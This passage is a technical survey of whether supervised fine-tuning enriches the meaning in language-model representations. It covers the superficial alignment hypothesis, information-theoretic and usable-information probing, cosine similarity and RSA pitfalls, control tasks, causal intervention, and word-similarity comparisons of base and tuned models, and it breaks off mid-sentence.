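# Does supervised fine-tuning make language model representations richer in meaning than those of the base model?

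## The claim and where it comes from

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that can continue any passage. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into one that answers questions and carries out requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. Some researchers hold that SFT also brings the model's internal representations of words and texts closer to human meaning, making them useful even for judgments that the training examples didn't cover. Others think SFT mostly teaches the model what format its answers should take.

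### Pretraining and representations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes the loss for a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, and large when it did not. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

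A language model has several dozen layers between its input and its prediction, which Laubrock (2026) explains for psychologists in *Represented but misread*. Each layer computes an internal state for every token position. A mechanism called attention lets each state draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The model makes its prediction from the final layer's state at the last position. Each state is a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and that vector is the token's representation at that layer. A word therefore has a representation at every layer, and these vary with the preceding text. For example, "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". To represent a whole text, researchers commonly use the last token's vector or average the vectors of all the tokens.

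### What supervised fine-tuning changes

SFT continues training with the same kind of loss on different data. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a typical example from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples. The instruction is to write a short paragraph about a given topic, and a separate input field gives the topic, the importance of using renewable energy. The output is a paragraph that begins "The use of renewable energy is growing". Researchers call SFT instruction tuning when the examples span many tasks phrased as instructions. The FLAN collection, which Aw and colleagues also use, has 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks.

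Call the tokens of the instruction and its input $I_1, \dots, I_m$, and those of the answer $C_1, \dots, C_n$. The loss that Shi gives for instruction tuning is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

This is the pretraining loss without the terms for the instruction. In the Alpaca example, the loss includes the model's predictions of "renewable energy" in the paragraph but not in the request.

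The representations of the request still change. Every answer token depends, through attention, on the instruction's hidden states, so an update that improves the answer can also alter how the network encodes the question. The same weights also process all other text, so training on a paragraph about renewable energy could in principle move the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" closer together or further apart. If updates didn't carry over to other text, SFT could hardly affect judgments outside its training examples.

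### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that fine-tuning adds meaning that the base model lacked. The weak form is that fine-tuning makes existing meaning easier to reach. For a model that reads sarcastic and sincere product reviews, the strong form implies that its vectors do not encode the difference between them until tuning adds it. The weak form implies that the base model's vectors already encode the difference, but only faintly, or that the later layers make little use of it when the model has to describe the reviewer's mood.

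Few authors commit to one of these forms, and some switch between them. Aw and colleagues compared language models with recordings of brain activity, found that the tuned models matched the recordings somewhat better, and pointed to "more accessible representations of world knowledge" as a key factor. "Accessible" is the weak form, but in their abstract they also claim that tuning improves the world-knowledge representations themselves. Their evidence on knowledge consists of scores on question-answering benchmarks, which can't distinguish between the two claims, because a model can score higher either by knowing more or by getting better at producing what it already knew.

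*Layer by Layer* (2024) comes nearer to the strong form. It says that instruction-tuned models better encode task-specific information for tasks with specialised vocabulary, and calls this "a capability not observed in pre-trained models". The claim rests on a correlation with measures of reading complexity in some layers of the tuned models, which is weak evidence that the information was missing before. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) also leans towards the strong form, in passing. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. It says that RLVR works within an existing semantic landscape, whereas SFT restructures the landscape. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) takes earlier work on attention heads and feed-forward layers as a sign that instruction tuning makes deep representational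 changes. It may well do so, but deep changes need not add meaning, because a network can rearrange its vectors thoroughly and still encode the same distinctions as before.

Developers also implicitly endorse the claim when they build reward models from a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number and is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned pretrained models on summaries of Reddit posts, then replaced the output with a randomly initialised linear layer that scores a summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) also started from a fine-tuned model when they reproduced the work in the open in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. *Tulu 3* (2024), a publicly documented post-training recipe, does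 the same, and Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) describe this starting point as the traditional choice in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*.

Starting a reward model from the fine-tuned model makes most sense if the fine-tuned model's representations suit human judgments better than the base model's do. Ahrabian and colleagues and *RewardBench 2* (2025) both report better reward models when starting from fine-tuned models. But the practice itself is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes representations richer in meaning. Stiennon and colleagues already needed the supervised model to write summaries for people to compare and to serve as the starting point for the model they later trained with reinforcement learning, so it was convenient to use it for the reward model too.

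### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the opposing view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for the later training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. These examples contained about 750,000 tokens, compared with more than a trillion in pretraining. Human judges rated the model's responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

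The hypothesis contradicts the strong form of the claim but is compatible with the weak form. Zhou and colleagues write that tuning may "expose" knowledge and capabilities that the model already has, which is close to the weak form. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quantifies this reading. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance, and estimates how long that program must be for someone who already has the model. Strong performance can take a program of megabytes to gigabytes with only a pretrained model, but less than a kilobyte can be enough after post-training.

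*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the LIMA experiments mainly tested chat-style answers, which mostly cosmetic changes can improve a lot, and left open the question of improvement at reasoning. A second gap matters more for representations. The hypothesis is about what a model knows and can do, which Zhou and colleagues judged from its outputs. A thousand examples are too few to add much knowledge of the world, but they may be enough to change the model's representations, since every update changes weights that are used for all texts. According to Laubrock, the hypothesis implies that post-training should leave the representations largely intact and change how the model turns them into an answer. An experiment on internal states can test that prediction.

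### Why "instruct" models are poor evidence about SFT

The obvious check is to take a base model and the "instruct" version that its developer released, and compare their representations. A good deal of the evidence has this shape. Unfortunately the instruct version has usually been through more than SFT. Huang and colleagues set out the classic sequence, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

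1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on human demonstrations, with the next-token loss.
2. Collect human preferences between pairs of answers, and train a reward model on them.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Recent recipes combine the methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) trains a family of open models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

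In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues tested 17 pretrained and 15 instruction-tuned models from public releases on judgments of word similarity. For some model families, they wrote, instruction tuning "appears to have aligned the internal representation spaces" with human judgments. The gain may be due to SFT, to a preference stage after it, or to both, and comparing only the final released models cannot show how much each stage contributed. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares base and instruct models on their knowledge of real-world statistics, likewise groups models tuned by self-instruction with models that had SFT followed by RLHF.

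This matters because the stages after SFT also change the model a lot. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tracks the effects of giving a model a persona across the training stages of Olmo 3. The effects changed by 0.89 of their previous size at the SFT step and 0.87 at the DPO step, although most of the DPO change was a rescaling. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that RLVR steadily lowered a measure of how many dimensions a Tulu model's representations effectively fill, in sharp contrast to SFT and DPO. Comparing only the base and final models combines such changes, so one can mask another. More SFT also can't replace a preference stage. The Olmo 3 team found that further SFT on the preferred answers made their model worse on every evaluation, while DPO, which contrasted the same answers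 with weaker ones, improved it at mathematics and code.

The base models need checking too. RLHF is not much of a problem in Aw and colleagues' comparison, since they list only one model, StableVicuna, as having had it. But their "untuned" T5 models had already had some training on supervised tasks before any instruction tuning, so the label is loose. Prompt format can also affect the comparison. Researchers often put questions to a tuned model in its chat layout and to a base model as plain text, so a difference between the answers may come from the layout. Laubrock's main comparisons use the identical plain prompt for both.

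### Designs that isolate it

Two kinds of study avoid most of this difficulty. One uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at the end of each training stage. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), these are scarce, so it remains unclear how each stage affects the match between models and people. Laubrock follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 from stage to stage. In one version of OLMo 3, reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base model, which shows what happens without SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues build reward models from each stage of Tulu 3. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trains simple classifiers on the internal states of OLMo 2 at different stages, and finds the largest change in their accuracy between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. It also warns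 that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The SFT stage introduces new texts and a new format as well as a new loss, and any of these could be responsible for the change.

In the other kind of study, such as LIMA, researchers do the fine-tuning themselves, with no further training afterwards. Aw and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, then trained a second copy on the same data with the instructions deleted. The second copy's representations also became more similar to the brain recordings, though less so, which means that exposure to the extra text accounts for part of the effect. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) also leaves out the instructions and trains base models on answers alone.

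Laubrock's training study has the tightest control. It fine-tunes the OLMo 2 base model under five conditions that share the same 20,000 conversations and differ only in a small set of added judgments about whether a human or an AI wrote a text, so a difference between two runs is hard to attribute to anything else. All of these controlled studies except LIMA use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

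## What "richer in meaning" can mean and how it is measured

On the standard definition of information, fine-tuning can't increase the amount of information about meaning that a model's vectors hold. Even a clean comparison between a base model and its SFT checkpoint therefore needs another definition of "richer."

### Why fine-tuning cannot add information

Let $X$ be a text, $Y$ a property of it, such as whether a review is sarcastic, and $R$ the vectors that a network computes from $X$. Information theory measures the uncertainty about $Y$ by its entropy $H(Y)$, which is one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information between $Y$ and $R$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces that uncertainty:

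$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The data processing inequality puts a ceiling on it:

$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$$

Anyone who has the text and the network can compute the vectors, so the vectors contain no information about $Y$ that the text doesn't. This holds for a base model, a fine-tuned model and a network with random weights.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the two sides are in fact equal under one assumption, which is that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the network has lost nothing. They worked with BERT, an early language model, and consider the assumption mild, although they ignore the rounding of numbers in a real computer. If it holds for a model both before and after tuning, then

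$$I(Y;R_{\text{base}}) = I(Y;X) = I(Y;R_{\text{tuned}})$$

Mutual information doesn't count a network's knowledge of the world as added information, because the definition assumes an ideal reader who already knows which answers go with which texts. This may look odd, since the phrase "the capital of France" doesn't contain the word "Paris", and a network that has learned the answer seems to add something. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research on representations should turn to how easily a reader can extract a property, but they leave the definition of "easily" to others.

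### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. In practice, the interceptor can learn almost nothing from them.

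So they measure information relative to a restricted reader. A reader here is any procedure that takes a vector and assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of procedures that the researcher allows. The definitions are

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

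The top line is the average loss of the best allowed reader when it gets the vector. $\varnothing$ means that the reader gets no vector and must predict from how common each answer is. Usable information is the difference between the two losses. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear functions, it counts only what a weighted sum of the vector's entries can pick out. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes its input, as it does in the extreme case of decrypting a message.

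How much information a representation provides depends on the probe used to read it. Suppose a review's vector has two entries. The first is +1 if the wording is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the second is +1 if the product worked and −1 if it broke. Call the review sarcastic when the entries disagree, and let all four combinations be equally common. A linear probe gets 0 bits about sarcasm from this vector, because sarcasm is uncorrelated with each entry and with any weighted sum of them. A small network with a hidden layer can compare the entries, so it gets the full 1 bit. If fine-tuning adds a third entry, the product of the other two, the linear probe also gets 1 bit, while the network gains nothing.

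### Content, geometry and deployment

"Richer" can refer to the content, geometry or deployment of a model's representations. Content is the information that a probe of specified capacity can recover from the representation vectors. Geometry is the distances and angles between the vectors. Deployment is which parts of a vector the model's later layers use to produce the output.

The strong form of the claim requires tuning to add information that no practical decoder could recover from the base model's vectors. The weak form can hold even if tuning only changes the geometry of the vectors, how the model uses the information in them, or how much of it a linear decoder can recover. The common measures differ in which of these changes they can detect.

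### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Linhardt and colleagues use it to get similarity judgments from a model without training anything. People see an anchor word and two targets, and say which target is closer in meaning to the anchor. The model's choice is the target whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's at a given layer. The researchers repeat this at every layer and report agreement with the human majority at the layer where it is highest. For the anchor *cat*, most people chose *meow* over *rat*, but *rat* had the higher cosine similarity in every pretrained model.

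It would be natural to conclude that those vectors lack the link between cats and meowing. But that doesn't follow. Take an anchor $C = (3,1,0)$ and targets $A = (-3,1,0)$ and $B = (3,0,1)$. Let the first coordinate be a nuisance, such as how frequent the word is, and let the other two carry the meaning. People choose $A$, which has the same meaning coordinates as $C$. Cosine favours $B$, because the large first coordinate swamps the rest. Multiplying every first coordinate by 0.1 reverses the choice:

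| | cos(C, A) | cos(C, B) | Choice by cosine | Choice by a probe that ignores the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | −0.80 | 0.90 | B | A |
| First coordinate × 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.08 | A | A |

The change in geometry makes the representations match human judgments where they didn't before. It doesn't change their content, because the meaning coordinates stay the same and multiplying by 10 would undo the change.

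*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds this problem in transformer language models, where a small subset of dimensions dominates cosine similarity. One remedy is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same spread. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares the rankings of cosine similarities before and after this step, on sentences containing noun compounds. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation was 0.96 with natural English sentences but only 0.65 with neutral ones. Rescaling can therefore substantially reorder a model's similarities without any training. A fair test of SFT would rescale the base model's vectors in the same way and check whether the gap to the tuned model remains.

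### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between a model's word vectors with the distances between human ratings or brain responses to the same words. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of words in each system. The score is the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation. The two systems don't need the same number of dimensions, which makes RSA convenient for comparing a model with a brain.

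In the example above, suppose people rank the pairs $C$–$A$, $C$–$B$, $A$–$B$ from most to least similar. The original cosines are −0.80, 0.90 and −0.90, which rank $C$–$B$ first and give a rank correlation of 0.5 with people's ranking. After the rescaling, the cosines are 0.83, 0.08 and −0.08, and the correlation is 1. RSA can be misread in the same way as a single cosine, because it also fits no parameters and a few large dimensions can dominate it.

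In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) connect RSA to the idea of a restricted reader. They measure how well three readers can use one representation to reconstruct another. The first may only rotate it, the second may also scale it uniformly, and the third may apply any linear map plus a constant. Giving the reader more freedom can't lower the score, so two representations can look different to the first reader and nearly identical to the third. In the fully connected networks among the 58 image models whose layers they compared, RSA scores closely tracked the second reader's scores ($R^2 = 0.912$). That reader can't shrink one coordinate on its own, which is why RSA registers the rescaling in the example. Almudévar and Ortega also found many pairs of layers that supported the same classifications equally well despite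 low representational similarity. They did not test transformers, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

Their work also suggests testing SFT by fitting linear maps between the base and tuned vectors in both directions. If a linear map can reconstruct the tuned vectors from the base vectors, tuning has added little that a linear probe could use. If the reverse map fails, tuning has discarded something. A high overall reconstruction score could still hide a new distinction that takes up only a small share of the variance, so researchers also need to probe for particular properties.

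### Fitted linear maps

Fitting a linear map sets the weight of each dimension from the data. The researcher finds the weights that best predict human ratings or brain responses for some of the stimuli, then scores the predictions on the rest. Xu and colleagues show that for a linear predictor with Gaussian errors, usable information equals the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the quantity being predicted.

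Shrinking the nuisance coordinate makes no difference to such a map, which can multiply the corresponding weight by 10 to compensate. The same is true of any rotation or reversible stretch. A rise in the map's score after tuning is therefore better evidence about content than a rise in cosine or RSA scores. Scale can still affect the result, however, because researchers with thousands of dimensions and few stimuli usually add a penalty on large weights, and small coordinates need large weights. If tuning enlarges a coordinate that matters, a penalised map can improve even though the base vectors held the same information.

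### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe tests whether a model's vectors encode a property in an easily readable form. The researcher freezes the model, trains a linear classifier to predict labels for that property from the vectors, and measures accuracy on new examples. High accuracy may mean that the vectors encode the property this way, or that the probe had enough capacity to learn the task by itself.

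*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the vectors or the probe's own ability to memorise words. The main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have got most of its part-of-speech score by memorising.

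Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Similarly, if fine-tuning made word identity easier to read, probes for many properties could do better on the tuned model than on the base model even though the tuned model's vectors encoded those properties no better.

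Pimentel and colleagues reject this approach. A probe's loss $H_q(Y \mid R)$ is never lower than the true conditional entropy, so it gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so in their view researchers should always use the best probe they can train. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is a large part of knowing a language. They are right about total information, but by their theorem that total is the same for base and tuned models, so comparing the two is informative only when the probe is limited.

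They estimated how much more BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech than fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT scored higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque it was 0.06 bits behind. The true difference can't be negative, because they assume that BERT's vector identifies the word, which is enough to look up its fastText vector. With limited training data, even a powerful probe partly measures how easy the property is to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this deliberately. It scores a representation by the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the vectors, so a probe that is complicated or needs many examples requires more bits.

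Control tasks can mislead as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method reached 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels.

Researchers now also design controls for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning, where a probe might predict the answer from a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed this control, so they were using more than position. Comparisons of base and tuned models need to rule out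 shortcuts such as text length and chat-format markers.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows what can happen without such checks. An earlier version reported that a small network, given a frozen model's states, could identify which of two replies a person preferred with 95.2% accuracy, but the tests had always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test, the network scored 94.9%, and swapping the replies cut this to 19.2%, because the network had mostly learned to favour whichever came first. Averaged over both orders, it was right 64.7% of the time. In the corrected study, a linear probe reached 61.5%, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9% on the same pairs. The linear probe evidently could not decode some of the content, which is a good reason to report results from probes of more than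 one strength.

Linear probes also can't always show how a model stores a property. Kirin examines whether a preference is a property of each reply or exists only in the comparison. A linear probe on the difference between two replies' representations computes $w^\top(h_A - h_B)$, which equals $w^\top h_A - w^\top h_B$, the difference between the two replies' separate scores. The probe would therefore give the same result under either hypothesis.

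### Causal intervention

All the measures so far examine the vectors without testing whether the model uses the information in them. A linear probe can detect sarcasm in a model's vectors, yet the later layers may not use that information when the model describes the reviewer's mood. Researchers test what the model uses by changing a vector during the computation and observing how the output changes.

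In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a sarcastic review and saves the vector at one layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on a sincere review, replacing the original vector with the saved one and letting the later layers run as usual. If the model now describes the reviewer as annoyed rather than pleased, something in that vector affects the description. A narrower version changes the vector only along the direction a probe has found. In the three-word example, one could swap only the meaning coordinates of $A$ and $B$. The later layers use meaning if this flips the model's stated choice, and word frequency if the choice flips only when the first coordinates are swapped.

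If an edit to a property's representation affects the tuned model's output more than the base model's, while probes read the property equally well in both, that would be evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model uses the property. Comparing output probabilities is fairer than comparing written answers, since a base model may not answer in the expected format. An edit that has no effect is weaker evidence, because the model may carry the same information at another position. Large edits can also create vectors unlike any that occur naturally, and their effects may reveal little about the model's normal behaviour.

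### How fine-tuning can damage representations

So far the question has been whether tuning improves representations or leaves them alone. It can also make them worse, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove for a simple network. The network computes $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ turns the input into features and the head $v$ turns the features into an answer. Linear probing trains only $v$, and full fine-tuning trains both. With a squared loss $L$ over training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient for the features is

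$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

For any direction $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, $x_i^\top u = 0$, so the gradient does not change $Bu$. Training therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the training set, but not the features in orthogonal directions. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

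A case with two inputs and one feature shows the damage. Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has found that feature, so $B = (1, 1)$. Every training example has $x_2 = 0$. Linear probing finds $v = 1$ and is right on all inputs. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and the first entry of $B$ and, with very small steps, stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $B \approx (1.27, 1)$. The network then fits the training data perfectly, because $0.79 \times 1.27$ is 1, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it gives 0.79 instead of 1. The distortion has also destroyed content, because $x_1 + x_2$ cannot be recovered from the single number $1.27x_1 + x_2$. With thousands of dimensions, a distorted representation may well keep enough for a new probe to recover the property.

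Kumar and colleagues then tested image classifiers on images similar to the training set and on images that differed from it, such as photographs after training on sketches. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar images and 59.3% on unfamiliar ones, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network was best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. In one dataset, they also measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning. The features moved an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a small difference in the direction the theory predicts.

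This result matters if SFT is meant to help with judgments outside its training examples, because that is where distortion does harm. But the proof doesn't show that SFT causes such harm. It relies on a head that starts far from its ideal value, whereas SFT normally keeps the output layer from pretraining. Reward models that start with a random scoring layer, like those of Stiennon and colleagues, fit the proof's conditions better. Fine-tuning can also beat linear probing on unfamiliar data when the pretrained features are poor. Still, the result shows that a gain on the tuning task can't be taken as a sign of better representations in general.

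### Which results would support which sense

The table shows the pattern to expect at a single layer if tuning changed only one thing. Real models may show a mixture of these patterns, and a change in what one layer uses will alter the vectors in later layers.

| What tuning changed | Cosine and RSA | Linear probe or fitted map | Stronger reader, such as a small network | Causal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
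| Content, for any practical reader | May rise, fall or stay the same | Better on tuned vectors if the new content is linear, with no loss of selectivity | Better on tuned vectors | No clear prediction |
| Content, for a linear reader only | May rise, fall or stay the same | Better on tuned vectors, with no loss of selectivity | Equal on both | No clear prediction |
| Geometry | Tuned vectors closer to people, until the base vectors get a suitable rescaling | Equal on both, apart from effects of a weight penalty | Equal on both | Equivalent edits have equal effects |
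| Deployment | Equal on both | Equal on both | Equal on both | The same edit affects the tuned model's output more |

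## Comparisons with human similarity judgments

On average, tuned models' representations match human judgments of word similarity better than base models' do, but two model families account for most of the difference. This evidence comes from Linhardt and colleagues, who used the cosine similarity between representations to determine each model's choices. A change in the geometry of the representations alone can improve such choices.

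### The triplet task

People use rating scales differently, so their similarity scores from 1 to 10 are hard to compare. Linhardt and colleagues used an existing dataset, the three-terms task, which avoids this problem because raters only choose which of two targets is closer in meaning to an anchor. The dataset has judgments from 1,322 raters on 2,555 triplets, with at least 17 judgments per triplet. The researchers excluded 16 ties, leaving 2,539 triplets with a majority choice.

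The researchers fed each word to a model separately and recorded the vector at the word's last token. A model's score is the share of triplets on which its choice, based on cosine similarity, matches the choice most people made. They calculated this score for the output of every attention and feed-forward layer, and for the residual stream, the running total to which those layers add their outputs. They reported each model's score at its best point, which they chose using the same triplets, so the scores are slightly too high for both base and tuned models.

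Random guessing would score 0.50. The average rater agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Linhardt and colleagues also report a score of 0.74 for similarity computed from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which are human ratings of how strongly each word relates to the senses and to parts of the body.

### Scores for base and tuned models

Fourteen of the models come in both a base and a tuned version:

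| Family | Pairs | Base | Tuned | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-4B | 1 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B to 7B) | 4 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.78–0.80 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 2 | 0.77 | 0.79–0.82 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B to 8B) | 3 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.80–0.82 | 1.3 |
| OpenELM (270M to 3B) | 4 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 | −0.5 |

The mean gain over all 14 pairs is about 5.6 points. Without the Qwen and Minitron pairs, the mean is about 1 point, and more than half of that comes from Gemma 2 9B, which gained 5 points. The seven Llama and OpenELM pairs gained 0.3 points on average.

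With 2,539 triplets, a score near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. It is probably smaller in practice, because both versions of a model are tested on the same triplets. The gains for Qwen, Minitron and Gemma 2 9B are far too large to be sampling error. The differences for Llama and OpenELM are small enough to be sampling error, and rounding to two decimal places could produce part of them.

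Linhardt and colleagues conclude that tuned models are "generally more aligned than their pretrained counterparts", and alignment improved in 10 of the 14 pairs. But the average effect depends almost entirely on which model families a researcher includes, so it is a poor guide to how tuning will affect another model.

### Where tuned models still differ from people

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge similarity by association and models more often by type, which would explain why most people match *cat* with *meow* while the base models choose *rat*. People also match *dryer* with *lint* and *surfboard* with *pier*, while the base models choose *dishwasher* and, less sensibly, *toothbrush*. All the tuned models chose *toothbrush* too. The researchers list ten triplets that every tuned model gets wrong. The *cat* triplet isn't among them, but the list is only a selection,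 so this doesn't show that tuning fixed the error. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

The models also fail to reproduce how divided people are. Linhardt and colleagues scored human agreement on each triplet as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total, so a unanimous vote gives 1 and a tie would give 0. For the models, they used one minus the ratio of the smaller cosine distance to the larger. Distances of 0.2 and 0.8 from the anchor give 0.75, a clear preference, while equal distances give 0. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.4, and larger models did no better. Seventeen votes give only a rough estimate of how divided people are, which limits the correlation any model could reach. Even so, a model can match the majority about as often as a typical person does while its distances hardly distinguish the triplets that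 divide people from those on which they agree.

### Repaired geometry or added content

Tuning brings the Qwen and Minitron models up to scores between 0.78 and 0.80. The base models in the other three families already score between 0.77 and 0.82 through text prediction alone. If instruction tuning taught models something about word meaning that they don't learn from text prediction, those three families should have gained as well. They had room to improve, because a model that always picked the majority's choice would score 1, well above the average rater's 0.82.

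An awkward geometry in the Qwen and Minitron base models is therefore the likelier explanation. The correlation with human agreement also hints at this. It generally rises across layers with the share of majority choices matched, but some base-model layers fall below this trend, mostly in the residual streams of Qwen and Minitron. The researchers centred the vectors by subtracting the average over all words at each layer, which mostly raised the scores a little. But centring doesn't equalise the spread of the dimensions, so a few large ones can still outweigh the rest, as word frequency did in the earlier three-word example.

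A difference in the inputs may also have contributed. The base models received a bare word, preceded by a start-of-text marker only if the model required one. The tuned models received the word inside a chat template, so several other tokens came before it. Transformers often give the first token of a text an extremely large vector that depends little on which token it is. In a model without a start marker, a short word would be that first token, while the last piece of a longer word would come later. Cosine similarity would then partly reflect whether the tokeniser splits a word. A chat template would remove this problem, without any change to the weights, because no word would come first. It is a conjecture that this happened in Qwen or Minitron, but running the base and tuned versions on identical input would settle it.

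Two results complicate the geometric explanation. First, the reported score is the best over all the points measured, so no attention or feed-forward layer in a Qwen base model scored above 0.67 either. A few oversized dimensions in the residual stream wouldn't by themselves lower those layers' scores. Second, fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce the gain. Linhardt and colleagues tested two Qwen mathematics models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and the models' vectors scored only 0.64 and 0.71. These models are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, since the mathematics training of the underlying models could be responsible for the low scores.

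A linear readout fitted to human choices, applied to both versions of a model, would decide between geometry and content. Write $h_C$, $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the vectors of the anchor and the two targets. The readout predicts the probability that people choose $A$ as

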